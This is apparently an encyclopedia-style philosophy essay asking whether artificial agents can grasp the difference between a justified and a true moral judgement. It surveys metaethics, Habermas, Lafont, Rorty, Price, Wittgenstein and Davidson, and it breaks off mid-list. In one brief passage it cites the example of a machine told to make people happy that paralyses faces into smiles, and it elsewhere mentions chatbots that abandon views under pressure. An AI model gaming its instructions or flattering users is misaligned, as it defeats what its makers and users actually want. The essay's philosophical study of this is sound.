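# Can artificial agents grasp the difference between truth and justification in moral reasoning?

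## What does it mean for a moral judgement to be justified but wrong?

Moral epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies whether and how people can know right from wrong. One of its basic distinctions is between whether a judgement is justified and whether it is true. A physician in 1750 could have excellent reasons, by the standards of his profession, for bleeding a feverish patient and still harm the patient. Similarly, it seems that someone can support a moral judgement with every reason that the people around him accept and still be wrong.

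Whether a computer system could understand the difference between a justified moral judgement and a true one is a newer question, and some philosophers' work suggests it could not. Roughly, the argument is that people acquire moral concepts by making claims, hearing objections and answering them, in communities that have often been mistaken and have sometimes discovered it, while a system trained on text has only a written record of those exchanges.

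### Truth, justification and one judge

A moral claim is true if it is correct, whether or not anyone accepts it or can defend it. Theories differ on what makes a moral claim correct, and according to some, moral claims are neither true nor false. A claim is justified to the extent that the reasons available to a person or community support it. Justification therefore varies with who holds the claim and when, while on most views truth does not. Fallibility is the possibility that a well-justified claim is false.

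The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* defines moral knowledge, roughly, as justified true moral belief, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* lists the same three conditions as the minimum that traditional theories require. They are only a minimum because a belief can meet all three by luck. Suppose a woman follows the advice of a friend whose moral judgement is usually excellent, but this time the friend tossed a coin and happened to get the right answer. The woman's belief is true and she has good reason for it, yet few people would say that she knows. Moral knowledge is therefore a true moral belief held in a way that makes its truth more than luck.

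An educated judge in an eighteenth-century port might believe that slavery is permissible. The law allows it, his church teaches that scripture allows it, the writers he reads defend it, and the men he dines with would think the opposite view eccentric. He has heard objections and has answers that satisfy his friends. By inventing a few more beliefs for him, we can illustrate all four combinations of truth and justification.

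| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | "It is wrong to convict a man on forged evidence." The judge can give good reasons, and his circle shares them. | "Slavery is permissible." The judge cites law, scripture and learned opinion, and his circle agrees. |
| Not justified | "Slavery is wrong", if he came to think so only out of spite towards a planter who cheated him at cards. | "I may sell a free servant to pay my debts." Even his circle would reject his reasons. |

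The judge's defence of slavery may not belong in the top row, because people disputed his reasons at the time. The reasons available to him look ample only if one counts the views of his dinner guests and leaves out those of the people he was judging. The Quaker John Woolman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses by way of the philosopher Philip Kitcher, pointed out that Christians could not consistently profess the equal worth of every human being and tolerate chattel slavery. In 1777, enslaved people in Massachusetts petitioned the legislature for their freedom as a natural right. Ten years later, Ottobah Cugoano, a survivor of slavery in Grenada, published a book against slavery in London.

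A more theoretical objection is that the judge only seemed justified, because a group can be mistaken about what counts as a good reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the view that beliefs which go unchallenged in a given setting can support other beliefs. It replies that Nazis reasoning from their shared anti-Semitic beliefs get very little real justification that way.

One can accept this and still distinguish justification from truth. A stricter standard would require the judge to read Woolman and to adjust his verdicts on cases, his principles and his background theories until they fit together, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. He might give up many of his judgements along the way, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (following David Copp) asks why the judgements most resistant to revision should be likelier to be true than the ones he gave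 up. Their resistance may only reflect his upbringing. Justification would guarantee truth only under a standard so strict that hardly anyone could tell whether their own moral beliefs met it. The judge is therefore an example here of justification in the ordinary sense, which is relative to a person's own surroundings, and his were narrow.

In his 1986 essay "Pragmatism, Davidson and Truth", the American philosopher Richard Rorty distinguished several uses of the word "true", including a cautionary use that ordinary speakers make when they call a claim "justified, but perhaps not true". A friend could say this to the judge without citing a new fact or even thinking slavery wrong. He would be reminding the judge that reasons which satisfy everyone present might not satisfy someone who is absent or not yet born. Rorty thought the reminder needed only the contrast between present audiences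 and better ones. A moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or would agree to, takes the same words to contrast the judge's reasons with the moral facts. Both can use the phrase and teach it to a child, but the question for machines is whether a system could use it and mean anything by it.

### Artificial agents and their training

An artificial agent is a computer system that selects outputs or actions without a person choosing each one. Machine ethics studies whether and how engineers can give such agents moral capacities. Accounts of how much the field has built differ, mostly because people disagree about what counts as a moral judgement. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers describing 48 machines with some ethical theory in them. But Wendell Wallach, co-author of *Moral Machines*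 (2009), said on Carnegie Council's podcast *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines* that nobody had seriously tried to make a machine capable of moral judgement before Delphi, a program that learned from people's verdicts on everyday acts.

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), by the philosopher James Moor, sets out the field's best-known hierarchy of ethical agents. Ethical impact agents merely have actions with moral consequences, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations built into their design, such as a cash machine that pays out the right sum or an aircraft with an alarm that warns that the ground is close. Explicit ethical agents identify morally relevant information, weigh it and work out what to do when principles conflict. Full ethical agents do this and also have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts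 that are about things) and free will; normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor thought that researchers should aim at explicit agents and leave full ones to speculation. Tolmeijer and colleagues fairly object that he never defines a moral agent, which leaves it unclear whether an autopilot is an agent of any kind.

Since humans disagree about ethics, Moor prefers to test an explicit agent by asking for its justifications rather than comparing its decisions with ours. He would consider it competent in an area if its justifications were at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers. The judge could pass this test before a panel of his friends. Moor does specify "good" decision-makers, and a panel that included Woolman might have failed the judge, but whoever picks the panel has to know which moral reasoners are good. Persuasiveness by itself is evidence that a judgement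 is justified in the eyes of the people it persuades.

Most of the recent debate is about language models, which are trained to predict text. Software splits a large body of writing into short pieces, and the model assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the piece that did come next would have scored higher. After many such adjustments, the model has absorbed what the Blog of the APA (2026) describes as statistical relationships between words and concepts. Developers then train it further, typically on ratings of its answers, to make it more helpful and less offensive. *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (2025) argues that these additional techniques do not connect a chatbot's ethical knowledge to its ethical behaviour in conversation, and can make the disconnect worse. Neither stage needs to score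 answers for moral truth, because the first can rely on what people wrote and the second on what raters preferred.

### What "grasping the difference" could mean

Grasping the difference between truth and justification could mean having any of several abilities, and an argument that conflates them will seem stronger than it is.

The least demanding way to grasp the difference is to give different answers to "is it accepted?" and "is it right?". Children come close to this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which children past a certain age treat basic moral demands as holding everywhere, whatever a teacher says, and conventional demands as local and dependent on authority. A language model can easily give separate answers about slavery because modern writers have answered both questions many times. Those answers are weak evidence of how it would judge a practice that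 nearly everyone accepts now but later generations will condemn.

To have the concept of moral error, an agent must understand that a moral claim can be false however well supported it is, and have some idea of what would count against it. The judge has this concept. He thinks that the Romans, for all their learning, were wrong about gladiators, and he would not change his mind on hearing that every Roman approved. In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) offer a theory of meaning that extends beyond humans, and they conclude from it that a language model already grasps "the constructions of human society", including morality. Even if they are right, a model could grasp what a society has constructed without grasping that the society may have constructed it wrongly. An anthropologist, for example, can master the rules of a caste system without considering whether they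 are just.

The last trait is treating one's own moral claims as open to correction. The judge lacks it, because he applies the idea of moral error to Romans but never to himself. An agent with this trait gives up a claim in response to a good reason against it, but not in response to pressure alone. A chatbot that drops each moral opinion as soon as a user objects also lacks the trait, even if its replies sound modest. Someone can have the concept of moral error without habitually applying it to their own views, and this is probably true of most people on some subject.

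### The argument in premises

Different authors defend parts of the argument against machine moral knowledge, but no single published text is known to state all of it, so the version here is a reconstruction. The argument uses two further terms. A communicative practice is the shared activity of making claims, challenging them and answering challenges with reasons. Epistemic standing is whatever entitles an agent to be credited with knowledge, or to present a claim as known.

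1. Moral knowledge requires grasping that a justified moral claim may be false.
2. That grasp comes only with mastery of moral concepts, and an agent gains this mastery only by taking part in a communicative practice with a history.
3. Training supplies only a record of that practice.
4. A record gives a system neither the grasp nor a place in the practice.

So a trained system lacks the epistemic standing for moral knowledge.

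The argument needs both uses of "only" in premise 2. If taking part is just how humans happen to learn, a machine might learn some other way, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

Dogkas, in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, comes close to premise 3. He argues that language models hold no moral beliefs and do not track objective moral truths, but are "automated statistical mirrors" that return a compressed average of human norms. The second half of premise 4, about having a place in the practice, has more defenders. Monti, in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), uses Jürgen Habermas's framework, in which a norm is right if everyone affected could accept it in a free and inclusive argument. Monti argues that chatbots are not proper participants in such argument because they adapt to what users type without reflecting on and reorienting their own norms. Sparrow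 et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, adopt Robert Brandom's idea that an assertion is an act for which one can be held responsible. They argue that if machines cannot bear responsibility, this limits when their outputs can serve as reasons for belief.

Almotahari (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their partners, which is a form of respect, and we owe respect to those who respect us. We owe language models no such respect, so they are not cooperative speakers. A critic can reverse the argument and say that if models did turn out to be cooperative speakers, we would owe them respect. The argument therefore depends on the claim that we owe them none, which an opponent is unlikely to grant without further argument.

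Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) reach a broader conclusion in *The Epistemological AI Turn*. They hold that language models lack belief and justification and do not evaluate truth, and so have no knowledge of any subject on the traditional definition. The reconstructed argument is more interesting because it could be right even if a model knew plenty of chemistry.

Two texts come closest to making the whole argument. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) contrasts humans, who live in communities and form judgements there about true and false and right and wrong, with machines, whose purpose is to produce statistically plausible output. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, begins with the history of slavery, which shows that both the majority and the law can be wrong about ethics. A machine that reproduces majority opinion is therefore not guaranteed to get ethics right. His central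 case is Adam, who must decide whether doctors should go to great lengths to save his comatose father. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, follows its recommendation and sleeps soundly. Using an app to calculate compound interest would be unremarkable, but Sparrow thinks Adam's conduct is a caricature of moral reasoning, because the dilemma is Adam's own and the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person giving it. This objection differs from the one in the argument's premises. Sparrow accepts that ethics has right answers, and his objection would stand even if the app had a perfect concept of moral error.

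A system could be right about slavery every time and still lack standing, so the conclusion does not imply that a model's moral statements are false, or even unreliable. It does not cover every artificial agent either. Premise 3 does not describe Moor's favoured design, a program with a large hand-written script for selecting and processing ethical information, and it might not describe a robot brought up among people who argued with it.

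Premise 1 has the least support in standard definitions of knowledge. Defining knowledge as justified true belief doesn't require the knower to understand that she could be wrong. A small child seems to know that hitting her brother is wrong well before she could make sense of "justified, but perhaps not true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy even raises the possibility that musk oxen that form a ring around their vulnerable members have a kind of moral knowledge, though this would be knowing how to act, without any moral belief. A defender can reply that the premise concerns a more demanding kind of knowledge, which entitles someone to put a claim forward and stand by it. That is reasonable, but it makes premise 1 partly a decision about what to call knowledge.

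The meaning of "grasp" must then stay fixed from premise 1 to premise 4, which is hard to ensure. If grasping the difference only means giving separate answers about what is accepted and what is right, premise 4 is doubtful, because it seems an agent could learn to do that from a record full of such answers. If it means treating one's own claims as open to correction, premise 4 becomes more plausible, but premise 1 then implies that no dogmatist has moral knowledge, not even one who is unshakeably and correctly convinced that slavery is wrong. The argument is most likely to succeed if grasping the difference means having the concept of moral error, which even the judge had and which is demanding enough to raise doubt about whether an agent could learn it from a record.

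## Is there a moral truth beyond the best justification?

When the judge thinks that the Romans were wrong about gladiators, he is using the concept of moral error. Philosophers have several incompatible accounts of this concept in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. On some accounts, a moral claim could be false even if nobody could ever find a reason against it, while on others that makes no sense. So what a machine would have to grasp depends on which account is right.

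### Moral facts, local codes and no facts at all

Moral realists hold that the judge was wrong about slavery in much the same way that the physician of 1750 was wrong about bleeding. *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (Frank and Klincewicz, 2016) compares realist moral theories to scientific ones, since both aim to "get it right" about their subject matter. On this view, the judge was wrong before people noticed, and would still have been wrong if Woolman, Cugoano and the Massachusetts petitioners had all lost the argument.

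Moral realism allows a wider gap between justification and truth than any other theory. If it is right, every human being could agree on a moral claim after unlimited discussion and still be mistaken. Realists therefore have to explain how anyone could discover the mistake. A physician can discover that bloodletting does harm by counting deaths. Some realists think that moral properties have observable effects too, so that the injustice of slavery helps to explain why enslaved people revolted. Their opponents reply that suffering and anger already explain the revolts, so injustice adds nothing to the explanation.

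Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of some society or group. "Slavery is permissible" could then be true by the standards of the judge's society and false by ours, much as driving on the left is correct in Britain and incorrect in France. The judge would be justified but wrong only if he had misread his own society's standards. He may well have misread them, since a relativist can take Woolman's charge of inconsistency to show that slave-owning Christians were mistaken by their own code. But if the judge's society had removed the inconsistency by giving up its belief in equal worth, then on this view its members would have had no error left to discover, which is hard to believe. It is also unclear whose standards count, since the enslaved people of the port lived there too, and a relativist who consults only the judge's friends has already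 taken a side.

According to error theorists, moral judgements claim to state facts, but there are no moral facts, so the judgements are false. J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) is the classic defence of this view. On this view, the judge is mistaken when he calls slavery permissible, and Cugoano is equally mistaken when he calls it evil. (This assumes that "permissible" means that morality positively allows slavery. If it meant only "not wrong", error theory would imply that the judge was right.) If even justified moral claims are false, the gap between justification and truth doesn't help us choose between the judge and Cugoano. An error theorist can still detest slavery and correct the judge's false beliefs about the people he enslaves.

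### Error as the possibility of a better outlook

Expressivists think a moral claim expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. This seems at first to leave no room for error, because someone who dislikes olives is not mistaken about anything. Yet people seem to think their own moral judgements might be mistaken, and Frank and Klincewicz count this as evidence for the rival view that moral judgements are beliefs.

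The philosopher Simon Blackburn tried to show that expressivists can make sense of moral error. On his account, when I worry that one of my moral views is wrong, I am worrying that I would give it up if my outlook improved. Outlooks improve when people become better informed, more consistent, more imaginative or more sympathetic. The judge has never seen the inside of a slave ship or seriously imagined his own daughter on the auction block. If he did either, he would probably stop tolerating slavery, and in that sense his tolerance is an error even though his friends share it. Calling these changes improvements also expresses an attitude, in this case admiration for sympathy and contempt for callousness. Blackburn accepts this. He does not think anyone can judge attitudes from a position outside all of them.

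In 2007 Andy Egan raised a problem for this account. Suppose the judge regards sympathy for enslaved people as a weakness, and his view of slavery would survive every change he would count as an improvement. We can still call him wrong, since we are expressing our own attitudes. But he apparently cannot suspect himself of this kind of error, although he can suspect everybody else of it. A defender of Blackburn could reply that the judge's standards of improvement can also be improved. That is plausible, but it makes it harder to say what distinguishes an improvement from a mere change.

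### Habermas on truth and rightness

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) also wanted to allow for moral error without independent moral facts, but he looked for the improvement in conversation between people instead of in one person's outlook. He thought that anyone who makes a claim tacitly undertakes to defend it. If somebody challenges the claim, the speakers can move into what he called discourse, in which they test it by giving reasons. People who argue in this way have to assume that certain conditions hold, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the four that Habermas considered most important:

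- The participants have not excluded anyone who could make a relevant contribution.
- All of them have an equal voice.
- They are free to speak honestly, without deceiving others or themselves.
- Nothing in the process coerces them.

Real discussions rarely meet these conditions, and no one can verify that a discussion has met them in full. The conditions still matter in practice, because people stop trusting a verdict when they learn that somebody threatened a witness.

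Habermas at first seemed to explain every kind of truth in this way, including factual truth: a factual claim was true if everyone would agree to it in an ideal discussion. He later abandoned this view for factual claims. In *Truth and Justification*, Habermas (2003) asks how the world can exist independently of our descriptions when we can reach it only through language. His answer combines realism about objects with fallibilism about beliefs. Ueda (2020), in *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth*, quotes his remark that truth "transcends justification". For example, a bridge can collapse even if every engineer in the country approved the design. Ueda explains that people have to be realists in daily life because they all have to cope with the same objective world.

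Habermas thought that nothing in ethics corresponds to the bridge. On his view, a moral norm tells people how to treat one another rather than describing an object that might turn out to be different, and it is right if it deserves their acceptance. To deserve acceptance is just to pass the test of free and inclusive argument set out in his discourse principle (Habermas, 1998). A stronger principle, (U), applies specifically to moral norms. A norm is valid under (U) if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable consequences that everybody's following it would have for each person's interests and values.

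Habermas originally hoped to derive his universalization principle (U) from the rules of argument and a modest idea of what it is to justify a norm. If he had succeeded, even a moral sceptic would have been committed to (U) simply by arguing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports that none of his critics, and perhaps only one of his followers, thinks the derivation works. He later presented (U) as a hypothesis that best explains what people do when they justify moral norms to one another.

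The judge's discussions of slavery fail on almost every count. His dinner guests agree with him, but they have excluded the people whom slavery affects most, and those people could not have spoken freely if he had invited them. Slavery would satisfy (U) only if an enslaved man accepted, without coercion, the consequences of being someone's property. That is very hard to imagine, since his owners need whips and chains to keep him. The judge's view is therefore justified in the eyes of his circle but wrong, and what makes it wrong is that a free and inclusive discussion would have rejected it.

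Suppose someone asks whether slavery might still have been wrong if everyone, including the enslaved, had accepted it in an ideal discussion. A realist can answer yes. Habermas has to say that ideal agreement settles the question, because on his view a moral agreement can be mistaken only if it differs from what people would agree to in an ideal discussion. But in practice nobody can verify that a discussion was ideal, so a follower of Habermas has as much reason as a realist to say "justified, but perhaps not right".

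### Does agreement depend on rightness?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks Habermas was right to become a realist about facts and should have done the same for morality. According to Braga (2011), in *Habermas e a questão do realismo moral*, she rejects the claim that rightness is a purely epistemic concept, meaning that for a norm to be right is just for it to be acceptable or justifiable.

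Lafont (2002), in *Realismo y constructivismo en la Teoría moral kantiana*, starts from the way people talk about justice. They call a norm just or unjust, but they don't say that it used to be just and has since become unjust. They also assume that a clear moral question has one right answer. Lafont argues that this assumption makes sense only if there is something to find out, namely whether a norm is equally in everyone's interest, which Habermas had already made the criterion for a norm being right. Moral discussion therefore presupposes that human beings share some interests which none of them can rationally give up. If such interests exist, whether a norm protects them equally doesn't depend on what the people discussing it conclude. It is pointless to ask whether a norm is just if there are no such interests.

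Agreement should therefore depend on rightness. The enslaved man refuses to accept slavery because it takes something from him that he cannot give up. It seems backwards to say that slavery is wrong because he would refuse. If rightness came from agreement, the participants would have nothing to agree about until they had agreed. Lafont thinks Habermas's position then collapses into decisionism, the view that people decide the answers to moral questions rather than discover them. Decisionism leads to relativism, because different groups can decide differently.

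Christopher McMahon's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, points the same way. If a norm is valid only through the joint judgement of everyone affected, each participant has to wait for the others and has no reason to judge the norm from her own perspective. A planter who kept slaves in defiance of an agreed norm of freedom would also end the agreement and with it the norm, so nobody could tell him that he was mistaken. Habermas can reply that validity depends on what people would accept for good reasons, and that a planter's bad behaviour is not a reason. But then validity depends on the quality of the reasons, and Lafont will ask what those reasons are about.

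The two views can lead to different verdicts. Suppose people in a free and inclusive discussion approve a rule allowing doctors to prescribe a drug to pregnant women, and the drug later causes injuries that no one could have predicted at the time. Since (U) covers only foreseeable consequences, the rule seems to have been right when people adopted it. For Lafont, it was never equally in everyone's interest, so it was justified but wrong from the beginning. Her description seems more natural, although Habermas could say that the doctors' mistake was factual, not moral.

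Habermas's position is stronger than this suggests, because he did not think that just any agreement makes a norm right. López de Lizaga (2008), in *Ética del discurso y realismo moral*, distinguishes rational agreements from compromises between interests. A planter and a merchant who haggle over a cargo reach a compromise that depends on what each can offer or threaten, whereas Habermas's participants have to be convinced by the same reasons. López de Lizaga also argues that Lafont's realism creates problems that are hard to solve within discourse ethics. In his account, she takes objections that had worked against the consensus theory of factual truth and applies them to morality. Those objections were powerful because whether a bridge falls does not depend on what anyone accepts, and it is not obvious that human interests are independent of discussion in the same way.

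The judge's friends, for example, might have said that slavery served the interests of the enslaved by feeding and converting them. Answering this requires interpreting what people need, which people partly work out by talking to others. There may be no complete list of shared interests that exists before an agreement and that the agreement has to match. Habermas also thought that moral norms, unlike factual statements, have addressees. A norm demands something of people, so their ability to see why they should comply is part of what makes it valid, not just a way to check whether it is.

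Lafont still seems right about what people in a moral discussion must think about, since they cannot all be asking only what the others will accept. However, her realism is mild. It requires only facts about human beings, and the obvious way to learn whether slavery damages enslaved people's interests is to ask them, as Habermas wanted.

### Rorty and Price on whether truth is a norm

Habermas and Lafont both assume that people who argue are trying to do more than satisfy the best audience they can find. Rorty denied this. He did not think that truth is a norm or goal of inquiry, although Knowles (2026) makes clear that he did not think "true" means "justified" either. An inquirer can check whether a belief is true only by checking whether it is justified, so telling her to aim at truth as well would not change what she does. *On Not Selling Human Freedom Short* (Voparil, 2026) quotes Rorty's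 admission that "I cannot give any content to the idea of non-local correctness of assertion". On this view, the judge's opinion is incorrect by Woolman's standards and by ours, but there is no such thing as its being incorrect independently of anyone's standards.

Habermas objected that this leaves people with no rational motive to seek agreement outside their own group. If the judge's reasons satisfy everyone at his table, why should he read Cugoano's book? Rorty answered that the value of cooperative inquiry has only an ethical basis. People who want to be less cruel and less parochial will listen to more people. That may be a good reason for Rorty's readers, but the judge does not think of himself as cruel or parochial.

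The philosopher Huw Price offered a different reason to think that justification is not enough. Price (2026) recalls presenting the original version of his paper "Truth as Convenient Friction" at a workshop with Rorty in 1999. The published version distinguishes three ways to criticise a speaker. We can object that she does not believe what she says, that she lacks adequate grounds for it, or that she is wrong. The last criticism can apply even if she is sincere and has excellent grounds.

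Price imagines a community whose members make only the other two criticisms. They announce their opinions and check one another's sincerity and evidence. But if two of them disagree, and each is sincere and has good evidence by her own standards, neither sees anything to resolve, just as two diners see nothing to resolve when they order different dishes. The judge could say that slavery is permissible, Woolman could say that it is wrong, and they could part without either thinking anyone was mistaken. Price argues that we instead take disagreement to show that at least one person is mistaken, which gives us a reason to keep arguing. The norm of truth creates this pressure to resolve disagreements, which is the friction in his title.

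Rorty's defenders can say that standards of justification already provide friction if they include an ambition to satisfy better-informed audiences. Someone who feels obliged to answer every serious objection will keep arguing whether or not she has a separate idea of truth. This helps, but she still needs a reason to regard another community as better informed rather than just different, and the natural reason is that it has noticed a mistake her own community missed. Price seems to describe how people argue more accurately than Rorty does.

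His argument doesn't establish moral realism. Price calls his own view of truth "resolutely expressivist", because he explains the concept by what speakers do with it and doesn't think it names a property of beliefs. A person can therefore insist that either the judge or Woolman is wrong without believing in moral facts of the realist's kind. According to Price, speakers use "true" and "false" to approve or disapprove of each other's assertions. *Truth's dialectical role (2024)*, which builds on Robert Brandom's account of assertion, instead explains these words as ways to acknowledge a speaker's authority or refuse to. This explanation fits the judge's port uncomfortably well, since its laws and customs denied enslaved people authority before they had said anything.

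### A microscope, a weather forecast and what they leave out

Frank and Klincewicz ask what engineers could hope to build under different metaethical assumptions. Realists could hope for a machine like a microscope that detects moral properties people overlook. It might also avoid some human distortions, such as the tendency to care less about each victim as the number of victims grows. Antirealists think there are no mind-independent moral properties to detect. Frank and Klincewicz conclude that antirealists can expect a machine only to do what people do when they form moral judgements, flaws included, and they compare this machine to a weather forecasting model.

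Nobody would know whether the moral microscope worked. As Frank and Klincewicz point out, we could test its answers only by seeking reflective equilibrium with our other moral views. If the judge had a working moral microscope and it showed that slavery was wrong, he would compare the result with the law, scripture and his own considered opinions, and conclude that the microscope was broken. People can check an ordinary microscope against a ruled scale with known markings. The closest moral equivalent is a set of easy cases, such as whether it is wrong to convict a man on forged evidence, but getting those right is only modest evidence that the microscope would be right about disputed cases.

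The judge would have found no fault with the weather model, since it would have predicted his circle's views on slavery very well. The model could be wrong about what people will judge, but it would not need the idea that people judge wrongly, just as a forecast can be mistaken without the weather being mistaken. Frank and Klincewicz note that engineers can build such a simulation whichever metaethical theory they accept, because it copies human psychology whether or not that psychology tracks moral facts.

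These two machines are not the only options. Frank and Klincewicz mention Blackburn, the expressivist Allan Gibbard and the constructivist Christine Korsgaard as alternatives to strict realism and antirealism, but set them aside to keep the discussion simple. This is a significant omission here, because these philosophers try to explain moral error without the realist's moral facts.

Blackburn, for instance, could ask for a machine that improves a set of attitudes instead of just copying ours. It would add information, expose inconsistencies and draw attention to people who have been ignored. A program without attitudes might do this for a human user. But to be in error itself, in Blackburn's sense, it would need its own attitudes, and Frank and Klincewicz warn that emotions and desires are harder to build than sentence-like structures.

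If Habermas is right, the machine would have to simulate an ideal discussion. The judge's society gave enslaved people few chances to publish anything, so the machine could not simply average what people had said. It would have to work out which objections enslaved people would have made and whether anyone could have answered them. Habermas would treat the result as a proposal to put to real people, since he thought a moral judgement is fully reasonable only if it comes out of actual discussion with those affected. But he also had to let participants speak for people who cannot attend, including the unborn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this almost erases the difference between a real discussion and one a single person imagines. If a philosopher may argue on behalf of the unborn, Habermas needs a further reason to rule out a simulation. On Lafont's version, the machine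 would have to do something closer to social science and investigate which interests people share and which norms protect those interests.

A relativist's machine would model a culture, but it would need to do slightly more than forecast, because it should be able to tell the judge that his society's treatment of slaves violates that society's own principles. Error theory best fits the machine that Frank and Klincewicz think would be easiest to build, one that produces moral judgements with the structure of sentences but does not track any moral reality and has no motivation to act on them. They associate it with fictionalism, the view that moral claims are systematically mistaken but useful enough to keep making. For such a machine, grasping the difference between truth and justification would mean recognising that its own condemnation of slavery was false.

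An engineer who cannot tell which theory is correct might try to build the kind of system Price describes, which treats a moral disagreement as a sign that someone has made a mistake and looks for it on both sides, including its own. Realists, Habermas and Blackburn could all accept this goal, although they would explain the mistake differently. Relativists would object because they think the judge and his modern critics may both be right.

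## Do moral concepts require taking part in a shared practice?

A system that looks for the mistake on each side of a moral disagreement has to know what a moral mistake is. According to premise 2, an agent can learn this only by taking part in a communicative practice with a history. Philosophers have offered at least four arguments for something like this premise, but the arguments differ in what they count as a practice. One requires only two creatures, while another concerns whole civilisations.

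### Why a rule is not enough

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. His teacher asks him to continue it beyond 1000, and he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits his version of the rule as well as ours. The teacher could add a second rule explaining how to apply the first, but the pupil could apply that one oddly too.

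His feeling of having understood doesn't show that he has, since he also has it while writing 1004. If his own impression were the only standard, whatever seemed right to him would be right. Wittgenstein concluded that people must at some point grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this in what they do and in how they correct one another. On this view, there is a right way to continue the series because there is an established practice of adding 2.

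The rule "Do not be cruel" leaves at least as much open to interpretation. A nurse who causes terrible pain by cleaning a burn is not being cruel, but a boy who persuades his whole class to ignore one child is, even though he never touches anybody. Badea and Artus (2021) argue in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* that programmers face the same difficulty with any moral rule they write down. A capable machine may find an interpretation that is not strictly incorrect but that its makers would hate. For example, a machine told to make people happy might paralyse their faces into smiles (an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky). If the programmers forbid that, the machine may find another interpretation they would hate.

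Badea and Artus's best illustration is the "flying wedge" in American football, in which players once linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. The rules allowed it, but it was dangerous and dull, and the sport banned it. Badea and Artus point out that the rules had never mentioned skill or flair, and that people perhaps did not realise how much they valued skill and flair until the wedge threatened both. A player who defended the wedge by correctly citing the rulebook would still have been wrong about the game.

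They propose giving machines values, such as honesty or being trusted, and letting each machine work out how to live up to them. This seems to leave the problem unsolved, because the machine must still work out how to apply "be honest" to new cases, just as it would with "do not lie". They partly allow for this by having people repeatedly inspect and adjust the machine's behaviour. Trust has the advantage that we can measure it by asking people, but the judge would trust a machine that agreed with him about slavery.

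Simon Blackburn has raised a more basic objection to the idea that correctness comes from a community. He asks why a thousand people's conviction that they are right should make them right, if one pupil's conviction cannot. Crispin Wright, in a 1980 book on Wittgenstein, accepted that a community as a whole has no further standard to meet. That may be acceptable for even numbers, but in ethics it would put the judge's whole port beyond criticism. Other readers think that Wittgenstein never required a community. A castaway who notches a post every day, and later works out from the moon that he missed a day, has a practice and can make mistakes in it by himself. So Wittgenstein's argument seems either to need a community, which then cannot be wrong, or to allow for error without one.

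### Two creatures and a crab

Donald Davidson tried to explain where the idea of error comes from. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he argued that believing something requires knowing that one could be wrong. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket is surprised when he finds the pocket empty, and to be surprised he has to notice that his belief was false. A creature that only stopped reaching for a coin would have changed its behaviour without discovering a mistake.

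Davidson thought that this idea could arise only between creatures that respond both to each other and to the same object, an arrangement he called triangulation. Suppose a girl says "dog" when she sees a dog. Her response has many causes, including the dog, the light reaching her eyes and her nerve activity. If she were alone, nothing would single out the dog as the thing she was talking about. But her mother responds to both the dog and the girl's word, and the dog is the cause their responses share. One day the girl says "dog" when she sees a fox, and her mother doesn't respond as she would to a dog. Their responses usually match, so the mismatch leaves room for the thought that one of them has made a mistake. Davidson thought that they must also talk to each other before either can have that thought.

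The same point applies to cruelty. A boy laughs while his friend pulls the legs off a crab, and his sister winces. In "The Objectivity of Values" (1995), Davidson argued that people can disagree about values only if they share a great many of them, because otherwise we would have no reason to think they were disagreeing about the same thing. The boy and his sister wince at most of the same sights, so we can treat their different reactions to the crab as a disagreement about cruelty.

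However, a mismatch between two responses shows only that they differ. The girl can look again at the fox and notice its tail, but the boy and his sister have both seen everything that happened to the crab. It is also unclear why a mismatch needs two creatures. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, so one person can have mismatched responses to the same object. Davidson would say that a solitary creature just has two responses, and nothing makes one a correction of the other, but the same objection seems to apply to two people.

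Even if Davidson is right, his view does not support all of premise 2. In "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986), he denied that speakers need shared conventions to understand each other, since we can usually work out what someone means by a malapropism. On his view, a speaker needs someone to communicate with but does not need a shared tradition. A machine with a camera and one companion might meet that requirement.

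### "This act is cruel"

Brandom's *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality* starts from how speakers affect one another when they make claims. A speaker who calls a piece of cloth red commits herself to its being coloured and not green. A parrot can make the same sounds, but it commits itself to nothing because it has no idea what follows from them. The speaker must also expect people to ask for her reasons, and roughly speaking, she is entitled to the claim if she has good ones. Those reasons need not prove the claim. Richter (2020), in *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary*, takes an example from Brandom's later work in which a red sky in the morning entitles a sailor to predict a storm, although a rising barometer may lead him to withdraw the prediction.

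Two claims are incompatible, in Brandom's sense, if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. He uses this idea to separate "the swatch is red" from a claim about who may say so. The same can be done with cruelty:

- This act is cruel.
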